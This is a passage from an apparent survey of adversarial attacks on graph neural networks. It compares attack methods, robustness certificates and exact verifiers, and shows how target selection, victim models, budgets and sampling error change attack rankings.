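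Giving each attack the same search effort keeps one from looking stronger just because it made more attempts. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024) tested models in which nodes can exchange information without an edge between them. They gave a random search as many model evaluations as their gradient-based attack. On a dataset of discussion threads, the random search still never worked well, so the gradient-based attack's advantage there came from choosing better changes rather than trying more of them.

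Foth and colleagues also plot the strongest of nine attacks at each budget. This was usually the attack fitted to the model, but not always. Changes computed on a GCN did more damage than the fitted attack to one of the models on the discussion threads, as did some changes computed on other transformers on a fake-news dataset. A fitted attack can therefore miss the worst case, which is a good reason to include transferred attacks.

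Attacks given the same number of evaluations can still differ in effort. A gradient step takes more computation than a simple prediction, and some attacks get days of human work while others run with default settings. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends checking whether doubling the number of iterations raises the success rate. If it does, the search hasn't finished, and the result partly depends on where it stopped. The guide also recommends using different kinds of attack rather than many similar ones, since near copies take extra effort and don't add much to the union.

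Image researchers often use a fixed collection of attacks instead. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses AutoAttack, which combines four attacks with fixed settings and automatic checks that the search has converged. A fixed collection makes results from different papers easier to compare, because nobody can make a defence look better by leaving out the attack that breaks it. This approach has limits on graphs, since the attack that broke SVD-GCN had to be built specifically for that defence.

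The collection of attacks also has to match the kinds of change an attacker can make. *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2025) evaluates models on graphs whose nodes contain text, with attacks on both the text and the edges. It finds that models that are more robust to one kind of attack are often less robust to the other, and that GNNs' performance depends heavily on the type of attack. A worst case over edge attacks alone could therefore favour a model that is easy to fool by changing the text. Taking the worse of the two results would cover both, but only for an attacker who can make either kind of change. The result would also depend on how many changed words count as equivalent to one changed edge.

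## How far can the strongest known attack be from the true worst case?

The margin left by the strongest known attack is an upper bound $U$ on a node's worst-case margin, and a certificate proves a lower bound $L$. With $\Phi_\Delta$ again standing for all graphs within the budget, the true value lies between the two:

$$L\le M_v^*(\Delta)=\min_{A'\in\Phi_\Delta}M_v(A')\le U.$$

If $U$ is negative, the attack has flipped the node's prediction. If $L$ is positive, no allowed change can flip it. Otherwise the node is undecided. Suppose the strongest attack leaves a node with a margin of $U = 0.3$ and the best certificate gives a bound of $L = -0.2$. A better attack might flip the prediction, or a better proof might show that the node is safe.

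### Trying every change

An evasion attacker who can change only one edge can find the exact worst case by trying every possible change. If the change must be to the target paper's own links in Cora, this takes only 2,707 predictions. A poisoning attacker would have to train a new model for each change.

There are $\binom nk$ ways to change exactly $k$ of $n$ possible edges, and this number grows very quickly. The times below assume 10,000 predictions per second.

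| Edges changed | Target's own edges | Time | Any edges in Cora | Time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2,707 | 0.3 seconds | 3.7 million | 6 minutes |
| 2 | 3.7 million | 6 minutes | 6.7 × 10¹² | 21 years |
| 3 | 3.3 billion | 4 days | 8.2 × 10¹⁸ | 26 million years |
| 4 | 2.2 × 10¹² | 7 years | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | 24 trillion years |

Edges far from the target don't affect a two-layer GCN's prediction, so a careful search could skip much of the last column. The search is far smaller if the attacker can only delete edges. If 30 edges are close enough to matter, there are about 53 million ways to delete up to ten of them, and checking them all would take an hour and a half.

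A greedy search avoids this growth by choosing one edge at a time, but it can miss the worst case. Suppose a node has a margin of 0.9. Edge a alone lowers it by 0.5, and edges b and c each lower it by 0.3 alone. The greedy search picks a, and then adding b lowers the margin by only 0.7 in total. But b and c together might lower it by 1.0 and flip the prediction. This could happen if, for example, a hidden unit stays at zero until both new neighbours are present.

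*Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (Lu, Tan and Benedikt, 2025) shows that checking robustness is NP-complete even for a fixed GNN. Unless P equals NP, no method can be both exact and fast on every graph. Certificates therefore usually give a lower bound that is quick to compute.

### A certificate for changes to features

*Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) presented the first certificates for GNNs. Its attacker can change features but not edges. On a citation network, this means adding or removing words in the target paper and in papers up to two links away. The attacker may make at most $Q$ flips in total and change at most 1% of any one paper's features.

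For each wrong class, the certificate gives a lower bound on the true class's logit minus that class's logit. The node is safe if every bound is positive. The exact minimum is hard to find because the features are discrete and the hidden layer sets negative values to zero, so the certificate replaces both with something easier.

It starts by computing the lowest and highest input, $R$ and $S$, that each hidden unit could receive. This only requires adding up the flips with the largest effects. If $R$ is at least zero, the unit always passes its input through unchanged. If $S$ is at most zero, the unit always outputs zero. The difficult units are those with $R<0<S$, because an attack can switch them on or off. For these units, the certificate allows any output $h$ that satisfies

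$$h\ge0,\qquad h\ge x,\qquad h\le\frac{S(x-R)}{S-R},$$

where $x$ is the input. These inequalities describe a triangle that contains the true output. With $R=-1$ and $S=3$, an input of 0 really gives an output of 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 0.75.

The certificate also lets each feature take any value between 0 and 1, and counts half a flip as half a change. The problem is now a linear program, with a linear objective and linear constraints. Both relaxations only add options for the attacker, so the new minimum can't be higher than the true one. Zügner and Günnemann prove that the linear program always has an optimal solution in which every feature is 0 or 1, so relaxing the features doesn't loosen the bound, and all the looseness comes from the triangles.

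Solving a linear program for every node would be slow, so the certificate uses the dual problem, which searches for the highest provable lower bound. A small example shows the idea. Suppose the margin is 1.5, one flip would lower it by 1.0, another would lower it by 0.6, and the budget is one flip. Choose any price $\rho\ge0$ per flip, and split the harm from each flip into the price and whatever exceeds it. One flip accounts for at most $\rho$, and the excess can't be more than all the excesses together. The margin therefore can't fall below

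$$1.5-\rho-\max(1.0-\rho,0)-\max(0.6-\rho,0).$$

A Lagrange multiplier of 0 gives a lower bound of −0.1 on the worst-case margin, which doesn't show whether the node is safe. A multiplier of 0.3 gives 0.2, which proves that the node is safe. A multiplier of 0.6 gives 0.5, the exact worst-case margin. Every multiplier gives a valid bound, so the search can stop as soon as the bound is positive.

The full dual has one variable for the total budget, one for each paper's own budget, and one for each triangle. Zügner and Günnemann give a formula for the best values of the budget variables and a default value for the triangle variables. With these, certifying a node takes about as much computation as making one ordinary prediction per class. Using the default instead of optimising the triangle variables lowered the largest certifiable $Q$ by an average of only 0.54 flips on Cora ML and 2.3 on PubMed.

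The dual solution also shows which flips look most harmful. Making those flips and running the original network gives an upper bound on the worst-case margin. If this bound is negative, the flips make the network misclassify the node.

### How many nodes remain undecided

This method gives both bounds for the same model and budget. For normally trained GCNs and a budget of 12 flips, Zügner and Günnemann report roughly these shares of nodes:

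| Network | Certified | Broken | Undecided |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cora ML | 54% | 25% | 21% |
| Citeseer | 17% | 67% | 16% |

At most 30% of the nodes were undecided at any budget tested. On Cora ML, 75% of the nodes survived the attack, but more than a quarter of those lacked a proof of safety, which a reader could not tell from the attack results alone.

Zügner and Günnemann also trained GCNs to have higher certified margins. The certified share of nodes rose from 54% to 91% on Cora ML and from 17% to 76% on Citeseer, with almost no change in accuracy on the unlabelled nodes. At least 16 percentage points of the Cora ML increase must come from greater robustness rather than easier certification, because at most 75% of the nodes could have been robust before this training; the attack had broken the rest. The same calculation gives at least 43 points on Citeseer.

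To follow the training, they plotted an averaged worst-case margin. For a batch $B$ of nodes, it is

$$\frac1{|B|}\sum_{v\in B}M_v^*(\Delta).$$

They averaged labelled and unlabelled nodes separately. Since their method doesn't compute every $M_v^*$ exactly, the plotted values are presumably averages of the lower bounds. A negative average therefore wouldn't prove that any attack succeeds.

This average uses each node's margin under the change most damaging to that node. Suppose one altered graph gives two nodes margins of −0.5 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.5 and −0.5. The averaged worst-case margin is −0.5, but the average margin on either graph is 0. The measure therefore suits local attacks but is too pessimistic for global ones.

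During robust training, the average rose to Zügner and Günnemann's target logit margins of 2.2 for labelled nodes and 0.41 for unlabelled ones. During standard training it fell, though part of that fall could reflect larger logits rather than lower robustness.

### A certificate for changes to edges

Changing an edge affects how the model combines information from different nodes, which makes the problem harder. *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations* (Bojchevski and Günnemann, 2019) simplifies it by using a different model, π-PPNP. This model computes logits for each node from that node's own features, then takes a weighted average of these logits over the whole graph. Only the weights depend on the edges.

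The weights come from personalised PageRank. A random walker starts at the target $t$, follows an edge with probability 0.85 at each step, and otherwise jumps back to $t$. The weight $\pi_u$ is the share of time the walker spends at node $u$. If $H_{u,c}$ is node $u$'s own logit for class $c$, the target's margin over class $c$ is

$$\sum_u\pi_u\,(H_{u,y}-H_{u,c}).$$

The attacker wants to redirect the walker toward nodes whose features favour class $c$. If each node has its own limit on changes to its outgoing edges and there is no overall limit, the exact worst case is easy to find. The algorithm starts from any allowed graph and computes how much a walker at each node would contribute to the attack on average. It then selects the edge changes at each node that help the attack most, up to that node's limit, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. One run per pair of classes gives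 the exact worst-case margins of all nodes, so none are undecided. With 10,000 changeable edges, a run took a few seconds.

The drawback is that such an attacker can change edges all over the graph at once. In the setting used for robust training, each node's limit is its degree minus one. On Cora ML, with 2,995 nodes and 8,416 edges, these limits add up to more than 5,400 changes. A node that isn't robust to this attacker may still be safe from one who can change only five edges.

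An overall limit makes the problem much harder, because the best change at one node now depends on how much of the budget is used at the others. Bojchevski and Günnemann again relax the problem to a linear program, which gives a lower bound on the worst-case margin. If that bound is negative, they apply the changes from the program's solution and check whether the prediction flips. If it doesn't, the node's robustness is undecided.

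They also found that far more nodes were robust when the attacker could only remove edges than when it could also add them. A certificate that covers only deletions therefore gives little information about robustness to Nettack or FGA, which can also add edges.

### Exact verification

*Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening* (Hojny, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses mixed-integer programming to avoid undecided nodes. The encoding has one variable for each possible edge, equal to 1 if the edge is present and 0 if it is absent, and one for each hidden unit, indicating whether the unit is on or off. Linear inequalities make a neighbour's contribution equal its features if the edge is present and zero otherwise. The objective is the margin between the predicted class and a rival.

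A solver then splits the problem into branches, for example one with a certain edge and one without it. It discards a branch when a lower bound shows that the margin stays positive there. The search ends when the solver finds a negative margin or has ruled out every branch. It normally stops before finding the exact worst-case margin, since the sign is enough.

The speed depends on how tight the bounds are. In a small example with a budget of three changes, the bounds on a hidden value are −9 and 9 if the budget is ignored. Taking the budget into account raises the lower bound to −4. After the solver fixes four edges, the range shrinks to between −1 and 4.

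Hojny and colleagues tested this on whole-graph classification. Attacks could both add and remove edges, with a budget of 1% to 10% of the edges, and each problem had a two-hour limit. The graphs average 18 nodes in MUTAG and 33 in ENZYMES. The table gives results for the main setting, which uses the commercial solver Gurobi with the tighter bounds.

| Dataset | Problems compared | Solved | Average time | Proved robust |
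|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MUTAG | 1,589 | 1,589 | 60 seconds | 44 |
| ENZYMES | 5,915 | 5,895 | 75 seconds | 3,548 |

In these tests, the attacker had an overall budget and a limit on changes at each node. A node with the highest degree in its graph could take part in two changes, a node with one link fewer in one, and the rest in none. Each change counts towards the limit at both ends of the edge, so the attacker could only add or remove edges between the best-connected nodes. Even with these limits, almost no MUTAG graphs were robust.

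For single nodes in Cora and Citeseer, Hojny and colleagues allowed only deletions, up to ten overall and five per node. The solvers finished every problem almost instantly. But the test covered only one rival class per node, the next one in the numbering. The allowed deletions could still move a Cora paper that passes into one of the other five wrong classes.

Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2025) point out this weakness in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* and check all rival classes in the main tests of their verifier, GNNev. GNNev also handles models that take the mean or maximum over neighbours, whereas the earlier verifier handled only sums. In a comparison on the easier one-rival test, with up to two deletions and three-layer models, GNNev solved every Cora problem within 40 seconds and every Citeseer problem within 120 seconds. It can also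 handle added edges, but only from a list chosen beforehand, so its answer is exact only for that list.

RobLight, the verifier by Lu and colleagues, replaces the general-purpose solver with quick tests that return "safe", "broken" or "unknown". It splits the problem on another edge only when the result is "unknown". Liu and colleagues acknowledge that RobLight outperforms GNNev on edge changes.

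### Certificates against poisoning

A poisoning certificate has to account for every way the altered graph could affect training. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids analysing the training process by dividing the edges into $k$ groups, training a separate GNN on each group, and classifying by vote. Adding or deleting one edge affects only one group, so it can change at most one vote. If 500 of 800 GNNs vote for one class and 200 for the runner-up, each change can reduce the lead of 300 by at most two, so the attacker needs about 150 changes to overturn the result.

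More groups allow stronger guarantees but leave each model with fewer edges. Cora ML has 7,981 edges in the version used, so with 800 groups each model gets about ten edges. To compensate, each model adds artificial edges between nodes that it confidently assigns to the same class.

The method certified robustness to edge changes on networks of up to 19,717 nodes (PubMed). Adding the artificial edges was too computationally demanding on the arXiv citation graph of 169,343 papers. A similar certificate against changed training labels could be computed for a graph of that size because it doesn't need artificial edges.

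These guarantees have to beat a simple baseline, a network that ignores the edges and is therefore immune to edge changes. On Cora ML, this baseline classified 74.0% of the test nodes correctly, and an ordinary GCN classified 78.8%. Unless the voting models are more accurate than the GCN, their certified accuracy can exceed the baseline's accuracy by at most about five percentage points. Gosch and colleagues found that the edge guarantees from an earlier method, *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025), fell below the baseline.

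The certificate also applies only to the voting models. It gives no lower bound for the single GCN that Metattack or Nettack usually targets, so it can't show how close those attacks come to the worst case on that model.

### What a smaller gap would add to a ranking

Suppose attack A flips 40 of 100 targets and attack B flips 36. If a certificate proves that 58 targets are safe, at most 42 can be flipped. A has then found at least 95% of the possible flips and B at least 85%, so a better attack could flip at most two more targets than A. If the certificate proves only ten targets safe, up to 90 could be flipped, and A may have found as few as 44% of the possible flips. A still beat B in this test, but its lead of four targets is small compared with the number each attack could be missing, which is up to 50 for A and 54 for B.

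Certificates also help explain why attacks fail. No attack could have flipped a certified target, so failing to flip one doesn't count against either attack. If B flips a target and A doesn't, A missed a solution that exists. If a target is neither certified nor flipped by any attack, we can't tell whether the attacks were too weak or the node was safe.

The gap matters even more when researchers use attacks to compare models. Suppose attacks break 30% of model X's nodes and certificates cover 40%, while for model Y attacks break 40% and certificates cover 50%. The vulnerable share is then between 30% and 60% for X and between 40% and 50% for Y, so X could be less robust even though attacks break fewer of its nodes. If certificates covered 65% of X's nodes, its vulnerable share would be at most 35%, below Y's minimum of 40%, and X would be more robust.

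Exhaustive search could find the exact worst case for one-edge evasion attacks. In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, the best such attack on a GCN flipped about 32% of the Cora targets. Trying every one-edge change to the links of 50 targets takes about 135,000 predictions per trained model, or roughly 14 seconds at the speed assumed above. The result would show whether 32% is close to the maximum for attacks that change only the targets' own links.

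## How do the choice of target nodes and victim model change the ranking of attacks?

An attack's success rate applies only to the target nodes and victim model it was measured on. If one attack does better on nodes with few links and another on nodes with many, the choice of targets determines which ranks higher. An attack that ranks first against one GNN can also rank lower against another.

### Nettack's targets

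Zügner and colleagues chose the 10 correctly classified test nodes with the highest margin, the 10 with the lowest, and 20 more at random. Geisler and colleagues used the same numbers to test PR-BCD, and the GOttack paper follows the same rule. According to Ngo and colleagues, the papers that introduced FGA and SGA used random targets.

Nettack's rule for choosing target nodes guarantees that every experiment includes easy and hard cases, whereas a random sample of 40 could miss both extremes. Low-margin nodes are close to the decision boundary, so even a weak attack should flip some of them. High-margin nodes are harder to flip, so they can distinguish a strong attack from a weak one.

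However, the average over these targets doesn't estimate the success rate on the whole graph. Cora ML has 2,810 papers, and 80% of them are unlabelled. If the model classifies 85% of those correctly, there are about 1,900 possible targets. The ten with the highest margin are 0.5% of these papers but a quarter of the sample. The average is

$$S=\tfrac14S_{\text{high}}+\tfrac14S_{\text{low}}+\tfrac12S_{\text{random}},$$

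while the best estimate for the whole graph is almost exactly $S_{\text{random}}$. In this invented example, two attacks tie on the average but differ widely on the random targets:

| Attack | High-margin flips (of 10) | Low-margin flips (of 10) | Random flips (of 20) | Average | Whole-graph estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| X | 0 | 10 | 14 | 60% | 70% |
| Y | 6 | 10 | 8 | 60% | 40% |

Geisler and colleagues also restricted their targets by degree. They set the budget as a fraction of the target's degree and selected only nodes for which it came to at least one edge. With a budget of a tenth of the degree, every target therefore had at least ten edges, while with a budget equal to the degree, one edge was enough. So their success rates at different budgets were measured on nodes with different minimum degrees.

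### The design of the 2026 benchmark

Ngo and colleagues tested their seven attacks on six networks. Cora, Citeseer, PubMed and arXiv are citation networks, in which linked papers tend to share a class. Chameleon and Squirrel are networks of Wikipedia pages, in which linked pages often belong to different classes.

The benchmark has four undefended victim models and nine with defences. The undefended ones are the GCN, GraphSAGE and GIN, which each combine information from neighbours in a different way, and PNA, which uses several ways at once. The attacks could change between one and five edges per target.

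Ngo and colleagues tuned every victim on the clean graph for each of five data splits, except on the arXiv dataset, where they used only one split. For a GCN, they tried up to 2,187 combinations of settings, such as the number of layers and the learning rate, and kept the one with the best validation results. They tuned the surrogate models the same way. They then trained the chosen victim three times per split and attacked 50 targets each time. Tuning accounted for 354,501 of the benchmark's 453,461 training runs.

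The 50 correctly classified targets consist of the ten with the highest degree, the ten with the lowest degree, the ten with the highest margin, the ten with the lowest margin, and ten random nodes.

Ngo and colleagues argue that Nettack's rule underrepresents high-degree nodes and therefore exaggerates how well attacks work. This criticism holds for someone who wants to protect well-connected nodes, but less clearly for the average node. Nettack's 20 random targets include high-degree nodes in about the same proportion as the graph does, and such nodes are rare in a citation network. The benchmark gives the ten best-connected nodes a fifth of the weight, so its average doesn't describe the whole graph either. Its advantage is that it always includes such nodes and reports their results separately.

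### How much degree matters

The benchmark's low success rates on high-degree targets (5% to 28% without a defence) come from the three smaller citation networks, after retraining. Ngo and colleagues also broke down the evasion results of Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD by the exact degree of the target. These are some of the average success rates, with standard deviations:

| Degree | Cora | Citeseer |
|---:|---:|---:|
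| 1 | 88% ± 13 | 84% ± 13 |
| 3 | 79% ± 12 | 71% ± 14 |
| 5 | 61% ± 16 | 47% ± 15 |
| 8 | 50% ± 14 | 26% ± 18 |
| 10 | 31% ± 29 | 35% ± 30 |
| 12 | 47% ± 41 | 19% ± 21 |
| 14 | 6% ± 16 | 0% ± 0 |

The rates fall steeply until about eight links and then become erratic. Few targets have exactly 12 links, so the rise on Cora at 12 links may be due to chance.

Zügner and colleagues' own breakdown looks very different. It gives the share of targets that the model still classified correctly. The last column adds Nettack's budget, which is the target's degree plus two.

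| Degree | Correct on clean graph | Correct after Nettack | Changes allowed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1–5 | 87.8% | 0.3% | 3–7 |
| 6–10 | 82.3% | 0.9% | 8–12 |
| 11–20 | 100% | 1.4% | 13–22 |
| 21–100 | 100% | 3.6% | 23–102 |
| Over 100 | 100% | 5.0% | Over 102 |

Nettack flipped 95% of the nodes with more than 100 links, but it was allowed more than 102 changes for each one. No target in the benchmark received more than five. In the averaging model from the section on margins, a target with $d$ links flips once the attacker has added more than $(d+1)/3$ edges, so a target with 50 links flips after 18. Nettack's budget would allow 52 changes to that target, while the benchmark's largest budget would flip only targets with up to 13 links.

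The budget probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The original Nettack could also change features, and the benchmark's range of 5% to 28% includes weaker attacks and other victim models.

Ngo and colleagues also measured how success rates change when degree is a criterion for choosing targets. The rates fell by 9.8 percentage points on average, with falls of 6.9 on Cora, 7.5 on Citeseer and 15.0 on PubMed. The falls differed between attacks, which can change their ranking. For example, PR-BCD's success rate fell by about 26 points against a GCN on PubMed with three edge changes.

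Choosing targets with extreme degrees or margins can also hide differences between attacks. With five changes against a GCN on PubMed, FGA flipped 58.0% of the targets, Nettack 58.7% and GOttack 59.6%. Success rates would level off near 60% if almost all the low-degree, low-margin and random targets flipped and almost none of the high-degree and high-margin ones did. In that case, only a few targets could distinguish the three attacks.

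### When the mix of targets decides the winner

Suppose attack A flips 90% of low-degree targets and 10% of high-degree ones, while attack B flips 60% and 30%.

| Share of low-degree targets | Attack A | Attack B |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 74% | 54% |
| 40% | 42% | 42% |
| 20% | 26% | 36% |

A leads by 20 points in the first row and trails by 10 in the last, although neither attack has changed. If $w$ is the share of low-degree targets, A's lead in percentage points is

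$$30w-20(1-w)=50w-20,$$

so A wins whenever more than 40% of the targets have a low degree.

A paper can avoid this problem by reporting the success rate $S_{a,g}$ of each attack $a$ in each group $g$, along with the number of targets. Readers can then calculate the average for any mix they care about:

$$S_a(w)=\sum_g w_gS_{a,g},\qquad \sum_g w_g=1.$$

An average over all nodes weights each group by its share of the graph. If 95% of the nodes have a low degree, A wins by 86% to 58.5%. Someone worried about newly created fraudulent accounts might also put most of the weight on low-degree nodes, since new accounts have few links. Someone protecting a network's most prominent accounts would put most of it on high-degree nodes. If one attack leads in every group, it wins for every choice of weights.

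Reweighting doesn't make the estimate for a small group more precise. Suppose the experiment had 40 low-degree and 10 high-degree targets, and a reader wants the result for a graph with 20% low-degree nodes. B's reweighted lead is 10 points, but 80% of the weight falls on ten targets, and the standard errors are about 8 points for A and 12 for B. An experimenter who expects readers to care about high-degree nodes should include more of them from the start.

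### Different victims, different winners

The next table gives success rates from the benchmark for evasion attacks on Cora with two edge changes.

| Attack | GCN | GIN | GraphSAGE | PNA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PR-BCD | 53.9% | 40.5% | 35.5% | 43.1% |
| Nettack | 49.6% | 45.2% | 41.9% | 49.9% |
| FGA | 46.1% | 31.1% | 31.1% | 40.4% |
| SGA | 44.7% | 34.7% | 33.5% | 40.3% |
| L¹D-RND | 22.5% | 37.1% | 34.0% | 41.6% |

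PR-BCD beats Nettack by about four points on the GCN but loses by five to seven on the other three models, so a paper that tested only one model would get a ranking that depended on which model it chose. PR-BCD used a GCN as its surrogate throughout, so its changes may have fitted that kind of model too closely. Nettack's changes may carry over better because its surrogate, a simplified GCN, is cruder.

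L¹D-RND, the nearly random baseline, is far behind on the GCN but beats FGA on the other three victim models. This may be because it links targets to high-degree nodes, which get a small weight in a GCN but not necessarily in the other models. With one edge change, L¹D-RND had the highest success rate of the seven attacks against PNA on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed.

Defences also change the ranking. On the citation networks, L¹D-RND came last in every comparison against Jaccard-GCN but first in 26 of 30 against GRAND. FGA had the best average rank against ElasticGNN, which tolerates large differences between neighbours, but the second worst against GARNET, which rebuilds the graph from its main patterns before training. The attacks in these comparisons weren't adapted to the defences. GNNGuard deleted every edge in Chameleon and all seven attacks scored 0%, so they couldn't be ranked.

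### Tuned and untuned victims

Many earlier papers used the same model settings for every data split. To see whether this matters, Ngo and colleagues repeated their experiments without tuning. Tuning changed the success rates by between −16.4 and +19.1 percentage points, with an average absolute change of 5.2 points. SGA's success rate against GIN in the poisoning setting shifted by an average of 15.3 points across the five budgets.

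Tuning generally made victim models easier to attack on Cora and Citeseer, but on PubMed it sometimes made them harder to attack, especially GraphSAGE. Using an untuned victim can therefore often make attacks look weaker rather than stronger.

Against GIN and GraphSAGE, tuning also lowered L¹D-RND's success rate by an average of 9.2 points and its rank by an average of 2.7 places out of seven. For the other attacks, it's hard to tell how much of the shift came from the victim, because Ngo and colleagues tuned the surrogates at the same time. L¹D-RND has no surrogate, so its fall must come from the victim or from the targets, which also depend on what the victim classifies correctly.

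### Networks whose linked nodes differ in class

On the two Wikipedia networks, the order of the attacks is almost unrecognisable. These ranks are averages over undefended victims, budgets, and both evasion and poisoning, where 1 is best and 7 is worst:

| Attack | Cora, Citeseer and PubMed | Chameleon and Squirrel |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nettack | 1.6 | 7.0 |
| FGA | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| PR-BCD | 3.9 | 2.9 |
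| L¹D-RND | 6.3 | 3.1 |

The Wikipedia column shows averages of the ranks in the benchmark's detailed tables. In their text, Ngo and colleagues give Nettack a rank of 5.48 on these networks and call it second worst, but it ranks last in almost every comparison in the tables.

The reversal is large. With one edge change against a GCN on Squirrel, PR-BCD flipped 69.9% of the targets, FGA 62.4%, L¹D-RND 24.9% and Nettack 1.9%. Nettack probably did so much worse than the nearly random L¹D-RND because its surrogate misjudges these networks, though an implementation problem could have the same effect.

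The reversal may have causes besides links between different classes. Squirrel has about 42 edges per node and Chameleon 16, compared with about two on Cora. The victim models also differ, because PNA exceeded the 120-hour limit on both Wikipedia networks and GIN did on Squirrel. A cleaner test would vary how often linked nodes share a class while keeping the degrees and victim models the same.

L¹D-RND's results are a useful check on slower attacks because it runs so quickly. For 50 targets on Cora with one change each, it took 0.17 seconds, compared with 159 for PR-BCD. If a slower attack can't beat it in some setting, that attack's search isn't helping there. L¹D-RND is a tougher baseline than a fully random attack, which it beat in 84% of the settings where Ngo and colleagues compared the two, helped by its bias toward high-degree neighbours.

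### PR-BCD and SGA on arXiv

On the arXiv citation graph, Geisler and colleagues found that PR-BCD clearly beat SGA. In the benchmark, however, SGA had the higher success rate in all 20 comparisons, which covered each combination of two victim models, five budgets, and evasion or poisoning.

| | Geisler and colleagues | Ngo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model on which PR-BCD computes changes | The victim itself | A separate GCN |
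| Model on which SGA computes changes | SGC | SGC |
| Victims | GCN and SGC | GCN and GraphSAGE |
| Targets | Chosen by margin and at random | Also chosen by degree |
| Budget | 25%, 50% or 100% of degree | One to five edges |
| GCN evasion, smallest budget | PR-BCD 92%, SGA 58% | PR-BCD 23%, SGA 37% |
| GCN evasion, largest budget | PR-BCD 100%, SGA 98% | PR-BCD 39%, SGA 59% |

The most obvious possible explanation is access to the victim, which only PR-BCD lost in the benchmark. Geisler and colleagues' results show how much this access can matter. At the smallest budget, SGA flipped 83% of the targets when the victim was an SGC, like its surrogate, but only 58% when the victim was a GCN. PR-BCD, which attacked each victim directly, flipped 91% and 92%. One benchmark result also fits this explanation. SGA's evasion lead over PR-BCD was larger on GraphSAGE (20 to 47 points), which differs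 more from PR-BCD's surrogate, than on the GCN (13 to 19 points).

But lost access can't fully explain why PR-BCD lost to SGA on arXiv. In the benchmark, PR-BCD also used a GCN surrogate on Cora, where it still beat SGA when attacking a GCN. Its surrogate on arXiv was also closer to the victim than SGA's was.

Graph size might explain the rest. A target on arXiv has 169,342 possible neighbours, about 60 times as many as on Cora, and PR-BCD searches only random blocks of candidate edges. Geisler and colleagues found that block size mattered more on larger graphs, and that running the attack for longer could compensate for small blocks. SGA instead searches only the target's surroundings and promising nodes from the runner-up class. Search settings that are good enough on Cora could therefore put PR-BCD at a disadvantage on arXiv.

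The targets and budgets probably explain why both attacks had much lower success rates in the benchmark. Changing five edges is unlikely to change the model's prediction for a paper with hundreds of links. But each study gave both attacks the same budgets and the same kind of targets, so the differences between the studies would reverse the ranking only if PR-BCD were better on some targets or budgets and SGA on others. A small budget alone probably didn't cause the reversal, because PR-BCD's lead in the earlier study was largest at the smallest budget.

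Running PR-BCD on the benchmark's arXiv targets could separate these explanations, if it were done with the victim's own gradients and again with the surrogate's, each with small and large blocks. Until then, the two results are compatible, since PR-BCD was stronger when the attacker knew the victim and SGA was stronger when the attacker had to use a surrogate with the benchmark's settings.

### Sampling error

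Even with a suitable mix of targets, a small sample can put the wrong attack first. For $n$ independent random targets and a true success rate $p$, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With 40 targets and a success rate of 90%, the standard error is about 4.7 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 81% to 99%. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is about eight points. Halving the standard error requires four times as many targets.

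Published error bars need checking against this formula. Geisler and colleagues report that PR-BCD flipped a GCN's predictions for 0.65 ± 0.04 of the targets on Cora ML, at a budget of half the target's degree. The error of 0.04 matches the standard error for 120 targets. An appendix table comparing PR-BCD with Nettack lists the same result as 0.642 ± 0.004. The error bars in that table match the standard deviation divided by 120 instead of $\sqrt{120}$, which makes them about 11 times too small.

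Nettack's rate in that setting was 0.533, also with a reported error of 0.004. Using the reported errors, the two attacks are about 19 standard errors apart. With the corrected errors, and treating the samples as independent, they are only 1.7 apart.

The formula applies to randomly chosen targets, so it only roughly fits Nettack's selection rule and the benchmark. Deliberately including very easy and very hard nodes makes the average more stable, because their outcomes hardly vary. In the benchmark, Nettack's success rate on the Cora GCN was 29.6%. For one run with 50 targets, the formula gives a standard error of 6.5 points, while the actual standard deviation between runs was 5.2 points.

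Differences between trained models can matter far more than the choice of targets. L¹D-RND's standard deviation on the Squirrel GCN is 33 points, while random variation among 50 targets would produce only about six. Adding targets to each run would hardly help in this case, so the experiment needs more splits and more trained victim models.

### Paired tests

When two attacks are tested on the same targets and victim model, a paired comparison uses the data better than an unpaired one. Only the targets where the attacks' results differ help show which attack is stronger.

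Suppose A flips 30 of 40 targets and B flips 24. The success rates are 75% and 60%, but they could come from very different outcomes:

| | Both flip | Only A flips | Only B flips | Neither flips | p-value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Case 1 | 24 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 0.03 |
| Case 2 | 16 | 14 | 8 | 2 | 0.29 |

The p-values come from McNemar's exact test. If the attacks were equally strong, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one. In the first case, all six disagreements favour A, and the probability that all six would favour the same attack is $2/2^6\approx0.03$. In the second, A wins 14 of 22, and the probability of a split at least that uneven would be 0.29. A test that ignored the pairing would treat both cases alike and find no clear difference in either.

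A table of success rates doesn't contain enough information for this test, so papers would have to report the outcome for each target. If they also reported the margins, a paired test could use the difference in margins on every target, including those where both attacks fail.

Repeated runs on the same data split aren't independent, even in a paired comparison, so a cautious analysis would average the difference between the attacks within each split and then test those averages across splits. With five splits, a simple sign test can't give a p-value below $2/2^5\approx0.06$, even if one attack wins in all five. Comparing seven attacks also involves 21 pairs, so on average about one pair would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance even if all the attacks were equally strong.

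## What goes wrong when attacks are compared at different budgets?

The ranking of two attacks can reverse when the perturbation budget changes, even if the targets and the victim model stay the same. Papers also count budgets differently, so the same number can describe very different attacks.

### Ways of counting a budget

Ngo and colleagues allow the same number of edge changes, from one to five, for every target. Zügner and colleagues allow a number of changes equal to the target's degree (its number of edges) plus two. Geisler and colleagues allow a fraction of the target's degree in local attacks and a fraction of all the graph's edges in global ones. The table shows how many changes these rules allow for a node with three edges and one with 20, rounded down.

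| Budget | Node of degree 3 | Node of degree 20 |
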